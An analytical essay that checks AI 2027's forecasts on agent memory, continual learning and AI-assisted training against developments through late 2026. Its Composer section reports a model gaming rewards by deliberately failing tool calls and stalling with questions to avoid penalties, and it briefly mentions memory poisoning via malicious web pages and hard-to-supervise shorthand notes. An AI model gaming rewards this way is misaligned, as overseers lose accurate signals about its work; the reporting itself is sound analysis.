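OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. Users could tell the chatbot to remember something, and it could also pick up details by itself, such as the fact that a user owned a coffee shop. In April 2025, the month AI 2027 came out, OpenAI extended memory to all of a paying user's past conversations, according to an update to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). Free users got a lighter version that June. Google had let paying users of its Gemini chatbot refer back to old chats since February 2025.

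Agents fill their context windows much faster than chatbots do, because every web page or file they open goes in. In September 2025 Anthropic released a memory tool, which lets Claude keep files outside its context, and context editing, which clears out old tool results. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that the two together raised performance by 39% on an internal test of searching, while editing alone raised it by 29%. If both figures use the same baseline, adding memory to editing gained only about 8% (1.39/1.29), so most of the improvement came from editing. The test may understate the value of memory, though, since a search task usually fits in one session.

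By May 2026, several agents could share one memory. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store as a collection of text documents that the agent sees as an ordinary folder. In mid-2026 a store could hold 2,000 documents of about 25,000 tokens each, or about 50 million tokens in total, which is fifty times the million-token windows of Anthropic's newer models. A session could use up to eight stores, so a company could give all its agents a read-only store of company rules and give each team's agents another store that they could edit.

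Sharing creates some problems that a private notes file doesn't have. Two agents may edit the same document at once, so a program can have its edit go through only if the text hasn't changed since the program last read it. A malicious web page might also trick one agent into saving harmful text, which later sessions would trust. Anthropic recommends read-only access where agents don't need to write, and keeps every earlier version of a document so developers can trace and undo a change.

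Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, told Anthropic that memory had cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97%. Anthropic published the figure in a product announcement without describing the comparison behind it, so it is weak evidence of how well memory works in general.

Over many sessions, an agent's notes also fill up with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. In May 2026 Anthropic launched "dreaming", in which Claude reviews old sessions and reorganizes the notes. Unlike summarizing a single agent's conversation, dreaming can draw on the sessions of many agents (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, Claude reads an existing memory store and up to 100 transcripts, then writes a new store and leaves the old one untouched. A developer can compare the two before using the new one, or let dreaming update the memory automatically (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed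 Agents*, 2026). Dreaming was still a research preview in November 2026.

OpenAI uses the same word for a background process that builds ChatGPT's memories. The process had supplemented saved memories for about a year when OpenAI launched a new memory system based on it in June 2026. Users can read and correct a summary of the information ChatGPT has about them. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had cut the computing power required by a factor of five, which let it offer the system to free users too.

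### How an agent uses its notes

The battery agent could use Anthropic's memory tool. At the start of a session, Anthropic's software adds an instruction for Claude to check its memory folder before doing anything else. The instruction includes a warning that the context might disappear at any moment, and that Claude will lose any progress it hasn't written down.

Claude then asks for a list of the files. The laboratory's program, which controls the storage, returns their names and sizes. Claude opens the ones that look relevant, perhaps "simulation_results" and "next_steps", which adds their text to its context. As it works, it creates or edits files. The next session begins with the same instruction and the updated folder.

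Claude mostly decides what to record, within the laboratory's limits on what it can keep. Anthropic's *Memory tool* suggests that developers limit the size of files, tell Claude which subjects to write about, and delete files that nobody has opened for a long time. Deleting old files could be a problem in a month-long project. If the original question is in a file from the first day and Claude usually reads only the latest progress log, the laboratory might delete the only full statement of the project's purpose.

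Retrieval can also fail without anyone noticing. Claude chooses files largely by their names, so it may never open a badly named one, and it can't know what it missed. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends creating a progress log and a checklist of everything the project should include in the first session. Later sessions read both before starting, so each one sees the project's full scope, and they tick off an item only after testing that it works.

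### What a summary loses

The memory folder is for information that has to outlast a session. Within a session, developers mostly rely on *compaction*, which means summarizing the conversation as the context window fills. In the procedure AWS's *Compaction* describes for Claude, the software summarizes the conversation once it passes a chosen length, then drops everything before the summary.

Anything Claude leaves out of the summary is gone from its context. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on the company's guidance, says Claude Code tries to keep design decisions, unfixed bugs and implementation details. It discards redundant tool output and continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. This is sensible for programming, but Claude has to judge what is redundant before it knows what it will need. The battery agent might drop an odd simulation result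 on the first day and find on the tenth that it explained the later ones.

Developers can reduce the loss in a few ways. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* lists an option to keep the latest turns word for word and summarize only the older ones. Developers can also write their own summary instructions if the standard ones leave out something important. They can also combine compaction with the memory folder, as Anthropic does in Claude Code. The agent can then save the odd result to a file before the summary replaces it.

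OpenAI's method treats the user's words differently. In a passage of its documentation quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, OpenAI promised to keep all the user's earlier messages verbatim and to replace the rest with a single encrypted item. Under that rule, the laboratory's question, whether the additive works, would keep its original wording through every compaction, while the agent's own plans would go into the encrypted item. In a later version of the documentation, OpenAI makes a weaker promise, saying only that the compacted context can include items from the old one.

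A laboratory can read Claude's summary and notice that "whether" has turned into "that", but it can't do the same with OpenAI's encrypted item.

### How often memory fails

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is one of the standard tests of chat memory. It has 500 questions about long histories of conversations between a user and an assistant. Some require recalling a single fact, while others require combining several sessions, working out when something happened, noticing that a fact has changed, or saying that the answer was never mentioned. Commercial assistants and long-context models lost about 30% of their accuracy when they had to remember information over many interactions. The systems tested date from 2024, so this figure is mainly useful as a baseline.

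Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports newer results from OpenAI's own tests. From 2025 to 2026, ChatGPT's score rose from 67.9% to 82.8% for recalling facts, from 55.3% to 71.3% for following the user's preferences, and from 52.2% to 75.1% for staying accurate as time passes. The 2026 scores imply failure rates of about 17%, 29% and 25%. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked these figures, but the company had little reason to understate its own product's performance.

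Models are much better at finding information already in their context. The programmer Simon Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model of September 2026, scored 100% on the company's test of finding eight items in texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% in texts of up to a million. This suggests that many of ChatGPT's memory errors happen earlier, when the system selects what to store and retrieve. But the tests are very different, so this is only a guess.

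Following preferences is probably the most relevant of OpenAI's three measures for an agent's goals, because a preference, like a goal, has to affect what the model does long after the user stated it. This measure also has the lowest score.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's launch provided a comparison between two ways of managing a model's context on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and win in as few moves as possible. People can solve all the games. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, connects a model to the games through a *harness*, the software that shows the model each screen and passes its moves to the game.

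ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward notes that it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's system, which keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and compacts long conversations. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and are for games that the organization keeps semi-private. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons.

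| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at max effort, 45 at high and 80 at low. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper, costing $18,817 at high effort, compared with $40,705 with the Standard harness.

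OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

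Both comparisons are good evidence that a model plays much better if it can build on its earlier thinking. This may also explain an odd result in the table: with the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort. At low effort, it may have lost the ideas it worked out in its private reasoning, whereas with no private reasoning it had to put its ideas in the notes, which it kept. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result, and there could be other explanations.

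But the gap is weak evidence about long-term memory. Everything the model had to remember came from the game it was playing, so the test measures memory across steps within a task, not across separate sessions. The test also doesn't separate the effect of keeping the reasoning from that of compaction, because the Provider Adapter harness does both. OpenAI trains its models with their past reasoning available, so some of the loss under the Standard harness may come from Astra not being trained to work without it. If so, a model trained to rely on notes would lose less.

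The 99.9% also isn't evidence that vector memory works. OpenAI describes the reasoning state it keeps as private reasoning messages that stay in the conversation history. ARC Prize calls this state "opaque" because ARC Prize can't see it.

Readable memory seems able to produce the same result. Strands Agents, a developer of open-source agent software, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with a harness that let it run commands and work with files, and 30.16% without it. NVIDIA reported 100% for the same model in its own agent system. Both companies ran these tests themselves and were promoting their software. Writing and running code also helps a player in ways other than remembering, so these results don't isolate the effect of memory either. If they hold up, though, a model doesn't need hidden state to play these games nearly perfectly.

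Astra's notes under the Standard harness were hard to read because it invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of moves. ARC Prize could work out the meaning by looking at the game, but shorthand like this makes notes harder to supervise. AI 2027 had suggested that models might come to think in artificial languages if neuralese didn't arrive, and Astra's shorthand is a mild version of that in memory.

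### Memory held as vectors

Many text memories use vectors only as an index. The software turns each note into a vector, finds the notes whose vectors are closest to the current question's, and gives the model their text. In *vector memory*, the model takes the stored vectors directly as input, without converting them back into text.

The simplest kind would save the vectors that attention already keeps for every token at each layer. Suppose a model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token at each layer, using two bytes for each number. One token then takes up

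$$80 \times 2{,}048 \times 2 \approx 328{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

whereas the same token takes about four bytes as text. A million tokens would need 328 gigabytes instead of four megabytes. Companies do keep such vectors for a while to avoid processing the same prompt twice, but this only saves computing time, since the text would produce the same vectors again. To be useful as a memory, the vectors have to be much more compact, or hold something that the text doesn't.

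In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained a small set of attention vectors to stand in for a large body of text. Training the vectors to predict the text worked poorly, so they had a model generate conversations about the text and trained the vectors until a model using them answered as it would with the whole text in its context. On difficult long-context tests, the vectors performed as well as the full text and used 38.6 times less memory. Each body of text needs its own training run, so the method suits a company's manuals better than notes that change every hour.

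*M+* (2025), by Wang, Krotov, Hu and colleagues, comes closer to a memory that fills up as the model works. It builds on an earlier model that compressed what it had read into a pool of vectors at every layer, but forgot it after about 20,000 tokens. M+ adds a long-term store and a trained retriever that brings back relevant vectors while the model writes. This extended retention to over 160,000 tokens with similar GPU memory use, which is still far less text than the leading commercial models can hold in their context windows.

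*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2024) stores earlier text in the weights of a small network inside the model, and updates those weights as the model reads. Text that the network predicts badly changes the weights more, and old content gradually fades. The design handled contexts of more than two million tokens in tests of finding a hidden fact. Because this memory consists of weights, it borders on continual learning.

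All three show that vector memory can work in research models, but none shows that it beats a good notes file over a month of work, which a company would want to know before adopting it.

Vectors also have a disadvantage for goal continuity, because normally only the model that produced them or trained with them can interpret them, while any later model can read a text note. If a laboratory replaced the battery agent with a new model, the new model could read the notes immediately, but a vector memory would need translating or rebuilding. AI 2027's memory banks would therefore be good at keeping copies of Agent-4 consistent with one another, but worse at carrying anything over to Agent-5 unless Agent-4 designed Agent-5 to read them.

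### Text has arrived and vectors have not

Memory that persists between sessions was already on the market when AI 2027 came out, so its arrival can't be used to check the scenario's timing. It has since spread from chatbots to agents and become more reliable, though it still fails on a sixth to a quarter or more of the items in OpenAI's own tests.

Shared memory arrived earlier than the March 2027 date in *AI 2027*, but in a different form. About a year before that date, Anthropic's customers could set up shared stores of text files. Agents can use these to pass on what they have learned, and the files leave a record that people can read, but they don't provide the denser, wordless exchange in the story. In the scenario, Agent-5's single global bank doesn't appear until November 2027. Anthropic's stores are separate for each customer and limited in size, and nothing public suggests that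 a company runs all the copies of its own AI on one store.

AI 2027's prediction of memory held as vectors is not yet due. No leading company is known to store long-term memory this way in a deployed model. The forum post *Features that current AIs don’t have that future AIs will have* also describes the direct sharing of vectors between AIs as a future feature.

OpenAI's compaction item is the only product that leaves much doubt about whether it stores text or vectors, and public information doesn't settle the question. The older documentation said the item preserved the model's "latent understanding", which suggests vectors. But OpenAI also calls it a summary, and it can contain the definitions of a developer's tools, which are ordinary text. Encrypted text would explain all of this. ChatGPT's memory is slightly unclear too, because users see a summary of the memories, not the memories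 themselves.

An outsider could partly test whether an item is text or vectors by giving it to a model with a different design from the one that made it. If the second model continued the conversation correctly, the item would probably be text, since vectors from one model are usually meaningless to another. A failure would be weaker evidence, because OpenAI could have blocked the exchange.

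## Continual learning in 2025 and 2026

An agent that keeps notes changes what its model reads, but not the model itself. *AI 2027* predicted that by January 2027 OpenBrain would also be changing the model every day.

Researchers sometimes use "continual learning" both for updating a model's weights and for changing what the system stores outside them. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a learner by a pair $(\theta_n, s_n)$, where $\theta_n$ is the model's weights after $n$ updates and $s_n$ is whatever the system keeps outside them. Experience turns this pair into $(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1})$. An agent with frozen weights and a growing notes file can therefore count as a continual learner because $s$ changes, whereas Agent-2's daily updates in AI 2027 change $\theta$.

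The weights $\theta$ can also change in several ways. A developer can release new versions of an old model every few months, retrain a product's model periodically on customer feedback, or use users' reactions to update the weights within hours. A single copy could also change its own weights in response to its work, without a developer choosing what it learns. These methods differ in how much of one version survives in the next, which matters for goal continuity.

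### New versions of one base model

AI 2027 predicted that by late 2025 companies would "frequently" update their models. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) judges this correct. It says that companies were releasing models more often, and that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably different continuations of the same *base model*, meaning the model as it stands after pretraining. A footnote says that outsiders generally guess that these OpenAI models share a base model, but nobody has confirmed it.

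The reader who gave the prediction a B or B-minus had expected daily or weekly retraining, which AI 2027 had predicted for early 2027. But the reader remarked that people were still waiting for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.0 to "finish training". If users wait for a named model in this way, "finish training" isn't much of a misnomer.

A shared base model is also weak evidence of frequent updates, since GPT-4o came out more than a year before GPT-5. A better example, from the reader's comment, is that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two months and 12 days after Opus 4.5. "On schedule" still seems a fair verdict, partly because the claim was so modest.

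In one confirmed case, the code editor company Cursor built two versions of its coding agent, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, on the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights) of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Cursor started again from that checkpoint instead of continuing to train Composer 2, then Composer 2.5 inherits Kimi's dispositions but not necessarily those that Composer 2 acquired in later training. The same could be true of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. In AI 2027, by contrast, each day's Agent-2 seems to continue from the previous day's weights.

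### Retraining a product

Some companies retrain a narrower model whenever it falls behind. GitHub has shipped several major updates to the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company also retrains its code-completion model so that it handles new syntax and recent API versions. AI 2027's footnote about obscure programming languages predicted similar patching.

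Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees, sells a service that automates more of this. A customer picks an open model and connects it to the software its staff use. Trajectory then collects data on how well the model performs and automatically retrains it on that data. According to Inc. Russia, the legal AI company Harvey and the financial AI company Rogo use the service to teach models the finer points of analyzing contracts and valuing businesses. The founders say this differs from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people, because people keep control of the training.

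This kind of training can preserve what a model learned on the job, but only for one customer at a time. Harvey's and Rogo's models don't share what they learn, unlike the copies of Agent-2.

### New weights every few hours

Cursor has gone further than daily updates. Its Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and shows a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handled over 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a great deal of data on what users accept.

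Cursor turns this data into rewards. In a simplified version, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one the user doesn't accept, and gets 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by staying silent unless the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

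Cursor then uses reinforcement learning to raise the average reward. If a model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward, the average reward $J$ rises fastest in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

The average has to be over actions that the current model took, so Cursor needs new suggestions whenever the weights change. It has to release each version to users before it can train the next. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

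The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). Nearly all of the improvement came from holding back suggestions that users would have ignored or rejected, which makes the product less distracting but isn't evidence that the model learned to write better code.

By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method on Composer, its model for carrying out whole programming tasks. Each round starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and runs a set of tests on the new version, which it releases if nothing has become much worse. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reported that a round takes about five hours, which would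 allow nearly five new versions a day.

Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. The improvements are small but believable, because a company inventing results would probably choose larger ones.

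Composer also learned two unintended ways to avoid penalties. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command, so Composer began making such requests on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Without a fix, its rate of editing would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards. Still, the second problem shows how daily updates could gradually strengthen an unintended tendency while each version still looked acceptable.

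The method also depends on fast feedback. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour, while the battery agent might wait a month for one verdict on its report. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a finished result. *CLaaS* (2026), a research system that also trains on feedback from live use, stores past experiences and trains on them repeatedly. This gets more from each piece of feedback, but the stored experiences come from older versions of the model. Cursor avoids such data because it makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps.

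The most prominent claim that a leading company updates its model quickly is much less well documented. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.20 as a public beta on February 17, 2026. According to Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a vendor's blog, the model has a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that improves it every week from real-world use. A second post, Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, infers from Musk's promise of weekly improvements that xAI must be using continual learning or rapid fine-tuning. This is a guess, and neither post is good evidence that the model's weights changed weekly.

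Beta 2 came out on March 3, two weeks after the first beta. AIgazine reported that its release notes listed better instruction following, fewer false claims about the model's own abilities, cleaner mathematical notation and more reliable handling of images. These look like fixes to faults that people had identified. xAI may have made smaller changes between the two betas, but according to Editor J's *Grok 4.20 Launches with Multi-Agent Architecture, but Where's the Performance Leap?*, it published no official benchmarks when Grok 4.20 launched, so outsiders had no company baseline for measuring weekly gains.

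### Why new learning destroys old learning

Updating a model repeatedly can degrade what it learned earlier. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting* and published evidence of it in small neural networks in 1989. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many things.

In an invented example, a network with two weights outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. It starts with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and has already learned to answer 2 when the input is $(1,1)$. A developer then trains it to answer 0 when the input is $(1,0)$. The second input is zero, so $w_2$ has no effect on the error and doesn't change. Training lowers $w_1$ to 0, and the network gets the new task right but now answers 1 on the old one. The weights $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 2$ would have solved both tasks, but training on the new task alone left $w_2$ at 1.

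IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* divides the remedies into three kinds. Replay mixes old examples into the new training, which would push $w_2$ up to 2 in the invented example, but it needs the old data or a good imitation of it. Regularization limits changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, which can prevent the model from learning the new task well. The third kind adds capacity to the network for new skills, so the network becomes more expensive to run as it grows.

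Forgetting also depends on how much an update changes the model. Low-rank updates, which are restricted to a few directions, change it less and so cause less forgetting. *CLaaS* cites a 2025 finding that forgetting gets worse as language models get larger.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested this by teaching Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, twenty facts one after another. Varied examples of a fact helped a model use it to answer new questions more than strict repetition did. After later updates, a model sometimes stopped using an earlier fact but still gave it a raised probability, so a fact can leave a trace in the weights after the model stops using it. The experiment was about facts, but if the same were true of goals, a developer who trained a model against an unwanted tendency and then saw no sign of it couldn't be sure it was gone.

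Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has both expertise and a reason to be optimistic, since he has a training algorithm meant to cure forgetting and a new company, Oak Lab, that aims to build agents that learn continuously.

A developer who solved forgetting would still have to check each new version of a model. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that each new version requires more than computing time. A released model accumulates benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals that apply to one particular set of weights. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the file its developer released. But if the learning changes how the model behaves, users may not learn much about the new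 behavior from old tests of the unchanged file.

Cursor's automatic tests may be enough for a coding assistant whose users check its work. A company whose model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons would need to do more extensive testing every five hours. This need for testing could be a large part of why the leading companies still release models in separate versions, and better algorithms wouldn't remove it.

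### A model that learns from its own work

*Test-time training* trains a model on the input it has been given before it makes a prediction. For example, the training procedure might hide parts of a document and adjust some of the model's weights so that it predicts them better. This needs no user feedback, but the model loses what it learned before the next task unless the developer keeps the changed weights.

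Google's Nested Learning, announced in late 2025, treats a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Fast parts adapt to the current context, slower parts keep more stable patterns, and the deepest parts hardly change. Google built a prototype called Hope on top of Titans, its earlier design that stores memory in weights. According to IBM, Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and beat several rivals at finding facts hidden in long texts. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said the results did not solve the problem of forgetting.

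SEAL, a 2025 method from MIT, has a model write its own training examples from new material. An ordinary training algorithm then updates the model's weights on those examples. The model gets a reward if it answers questions better afterwards, so over time it learns to write more useful examples. The reward requires questions with known answers, which the battery project wouldn't have until the work was finished.

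Fan, He and colleagues (2026) also used no training algorithm in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a programming session in which it could read and edit its own weights. The session blocked the usual calculations for training a network, so the model had to work out every change by reasoning. It could run itself up to 20 times, for instance to compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems.

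One tool let the model weaken part of what a layer adds to the residual stream. If $W$ is a layer's output matrix and $u$ is a direction (a vector of length 1), the tool replaces $W$ with $W - \alpha uu^{\top}W$. For any input $x$, the amount that the layer writes along $u$ becomes

$$u^{\top}(W - \alpha uu^{\top}W)x = (1-\alpha)\,u^{\top}Wx$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the layer writes 30% less in the direction $u$, and its output perpendicular to $u$ stays the same. The model therefore has to find a direction related to its mistakes.

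The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems that the model hadn't seen. Much of the gain probably came from the model getting stuck less often. On one problem, the unedited model repeated a single sentence 549 times until it ran out of space. The researchers had asked for an edit that reduced this kind of failure, so the result is better evidence that a model can repair a specific fault than that it can learn new mathematics.

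In a second experiment, the researchers took a copy of the model and replaced eight rows of one matrix with noise, and the copy then solved almost nothing. They told the model only that some values were corrupt. It found the damaged matrix and wrote new values. The copy recovered to 83% of the original's accuracy on image tasks, though the model had worked only with text problems. Smaller models from the same family did badly in both experiments. When the 9-billion-weight version edited itself, its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

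Fan and colleagues started each of their eight sessions from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. They emphasize that the model in use only got better over the sessions, which makes the result sound more like continual learning than it was. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions, leaving three that took effect. If the sessions were independent and the edits equally likely to come in any order, three improvements of different sizes would come in rising order by chance one time in six. A more direct test would start each session from the previous session's edited weights and also check the skills that the model wasn't trying to improve. In that test, the first few edits might add up, or they might interfere with one another as ordinary training does.

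### One month before Agent-2

The table compares these practices with Agent-2 on four features of the prediction. "Unclear" means that public information doesn't settle the matter.

| | New weights at least daily | In use while it changes | Each version builds on the last | A leading company's main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 in AI 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
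| Models that customers retrain with Trajectory | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Cursor's Composer | Yes, at its fastest | Yes | Yes, between major versions | No |
| Grok 4.20 | Unclear, with weekly updates claimed | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues' model | No | No | No | No |

Composer comes closest to the prediction and goes beyond it in one respect: it learns from the work of real users, while Agent-2 learns from tasks that OpenBrain sets. Cursor was also updating its Tab model several times a day 16 months before the scenario's date. This shows that frequent updates to a model in use are practical, at least when feedback is plentiful and quick, but not that they would work for a general model doing research, where a result can take weeks and there is no quick approval from users.

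The prediction about daily updates is *not yet due* in December 2026. Allowing a month on either side, a leading company could still meet it on schedule until the end of February 2027. No leading company is publicly known to have done so, and nothing public clearly satisfies Douglas's forecast that continual learning would be solved in 2026. The persistent agents that OpenAI, Meta and Google introduced in 2026 retain context between sessions (Shivam, *Chatbots to always-on AI*), but they can do that without any change to their weights. Cursor's method may soon reach a leading company, since Cursor has begun training a model with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

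A leading company might already be doing this internally. It could train a model every day, let its own researchers use the latest version, and release a frozen copy every two months. The public would see the same sequence of numbered models as now. The reader who commented on the authors' grades guessed that the public gets the best coding agents only about a month after the companies do. If so, internal models can't be very far ahead, but the short delay doesn't show how often their weights change.

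Outsiders can't settle this by sending a public model the same questions every day either, because its answers can also shift when the company edits the model's instructions or the software around it. If February passes without an announcement, the verdict should be *cannot be judged from public information*, unless the leading companies say that they still freeze their models' weights before their own researchers use them.

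## AI systems in the training of their successors

A company that freezes its models' weights can still use each model to help build the next one. This work includes writing the training code, producing data and tasks, grading answers, choosing experiments and shaping the new model's values. By late 2026, AI systems were doing far more of some of these jobs than of others.

### Writing the code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts lines that go into production and that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Other software generated some of the merged code that Claude didn't write, so people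 typed less than 20% of the total.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more code isn't necessarily better code. Its engineers now mostly direct Claude and review what it writes, and this review has become a bottleneck.

Anthropic also gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible. Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting program was, so Anthropic can't train its real models 52 times faster. But the test stayed the same, so the rise is good evidence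 that Claude got much better at this kind of work.

OpenAI made a broader claim in July 2026, when it advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page system card, the document that describes a model and its test results, doesn't mention this. It is therefore hard to know how much of the work Sol did.

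### A loop for making training data

*Iterated distillation and amplification* (IDA) combines producing training data with grading. In the amplification step, a developer spends extra computing power to get better answers than the model usually gives, for example by letting it think longer or make many attempts. In the distillation step, the developer trains the model to give those better answers directly. The improved model then goes through both steps again. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to play Go this way, by searching through possible moves and training on the results.

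In an invented example, a model solves a mathematics problem with probability $p$ on each attempt. The developer lets it try four times, and a program picks out a correct answer if there is one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting a correct answer is

$$A = 1-(1-p)^4$$

With $p = 0.4$, this is 87%. Suppose training passes on half of the improvement, so the new model solves 64% of problems in one attempt. A second round takes it to 81% and a third to 90%. The gains shrink because the problems become too easy, so the developer has to keep finding harder ones. Real gains would be smaller than these, because a model that misunderstands a problem once will probably misunderstand it again.

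Developers can do all of this routinely when a program can check the answer, but it is much harder when the grader is another AI system with imperfect judgment. Suppose the battery agent writes a sound report 40% of the time, an impressive but unsound one 20% of the time, and an obviously bad one 40% of the time. An AI grader rejects the obviously bad reports but scores the impressive ones above the sound ones. If it picks the highest-scoring report out of every four, 97% of its picks get a good grade, up from 60% for single reports. But only 38% of the picks are sound, down from 40%, and 59% are impressive but unsound, up from 20%. Training on these picks would raise the agent's grades but make its work worse.

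*AI 2027* predicted that in March 2027 models would become good enough graders for IDA to work on such tasks. Anthropic already relies on AI graders to measure its own progress. For example, a Claude judge decides whether Claude Code completed a user's task, and by that measure success on the most open-ended tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. If the judge misses the same errors as the agent, the true improvement could be smaller.

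### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic tested Claude's research judgment on 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Claude saw the session up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, made the better choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% in April 2026.

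The test favored Claude because Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, models did better only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Claude would make the better choice roughly 40% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, though both figures depend on a Claude model's judgment of which choice was better.

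Agents can make up for weaker judgment by trying many ideas if they have a reliable score to improve. In April 2026 Anthropic asked teams of Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the percentage they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people chose both the problem and the score.

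Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research tasks without a score, giving them the questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running Claude Opus 4.8, and additional computing power for experiments. The human researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

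The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterward. They finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

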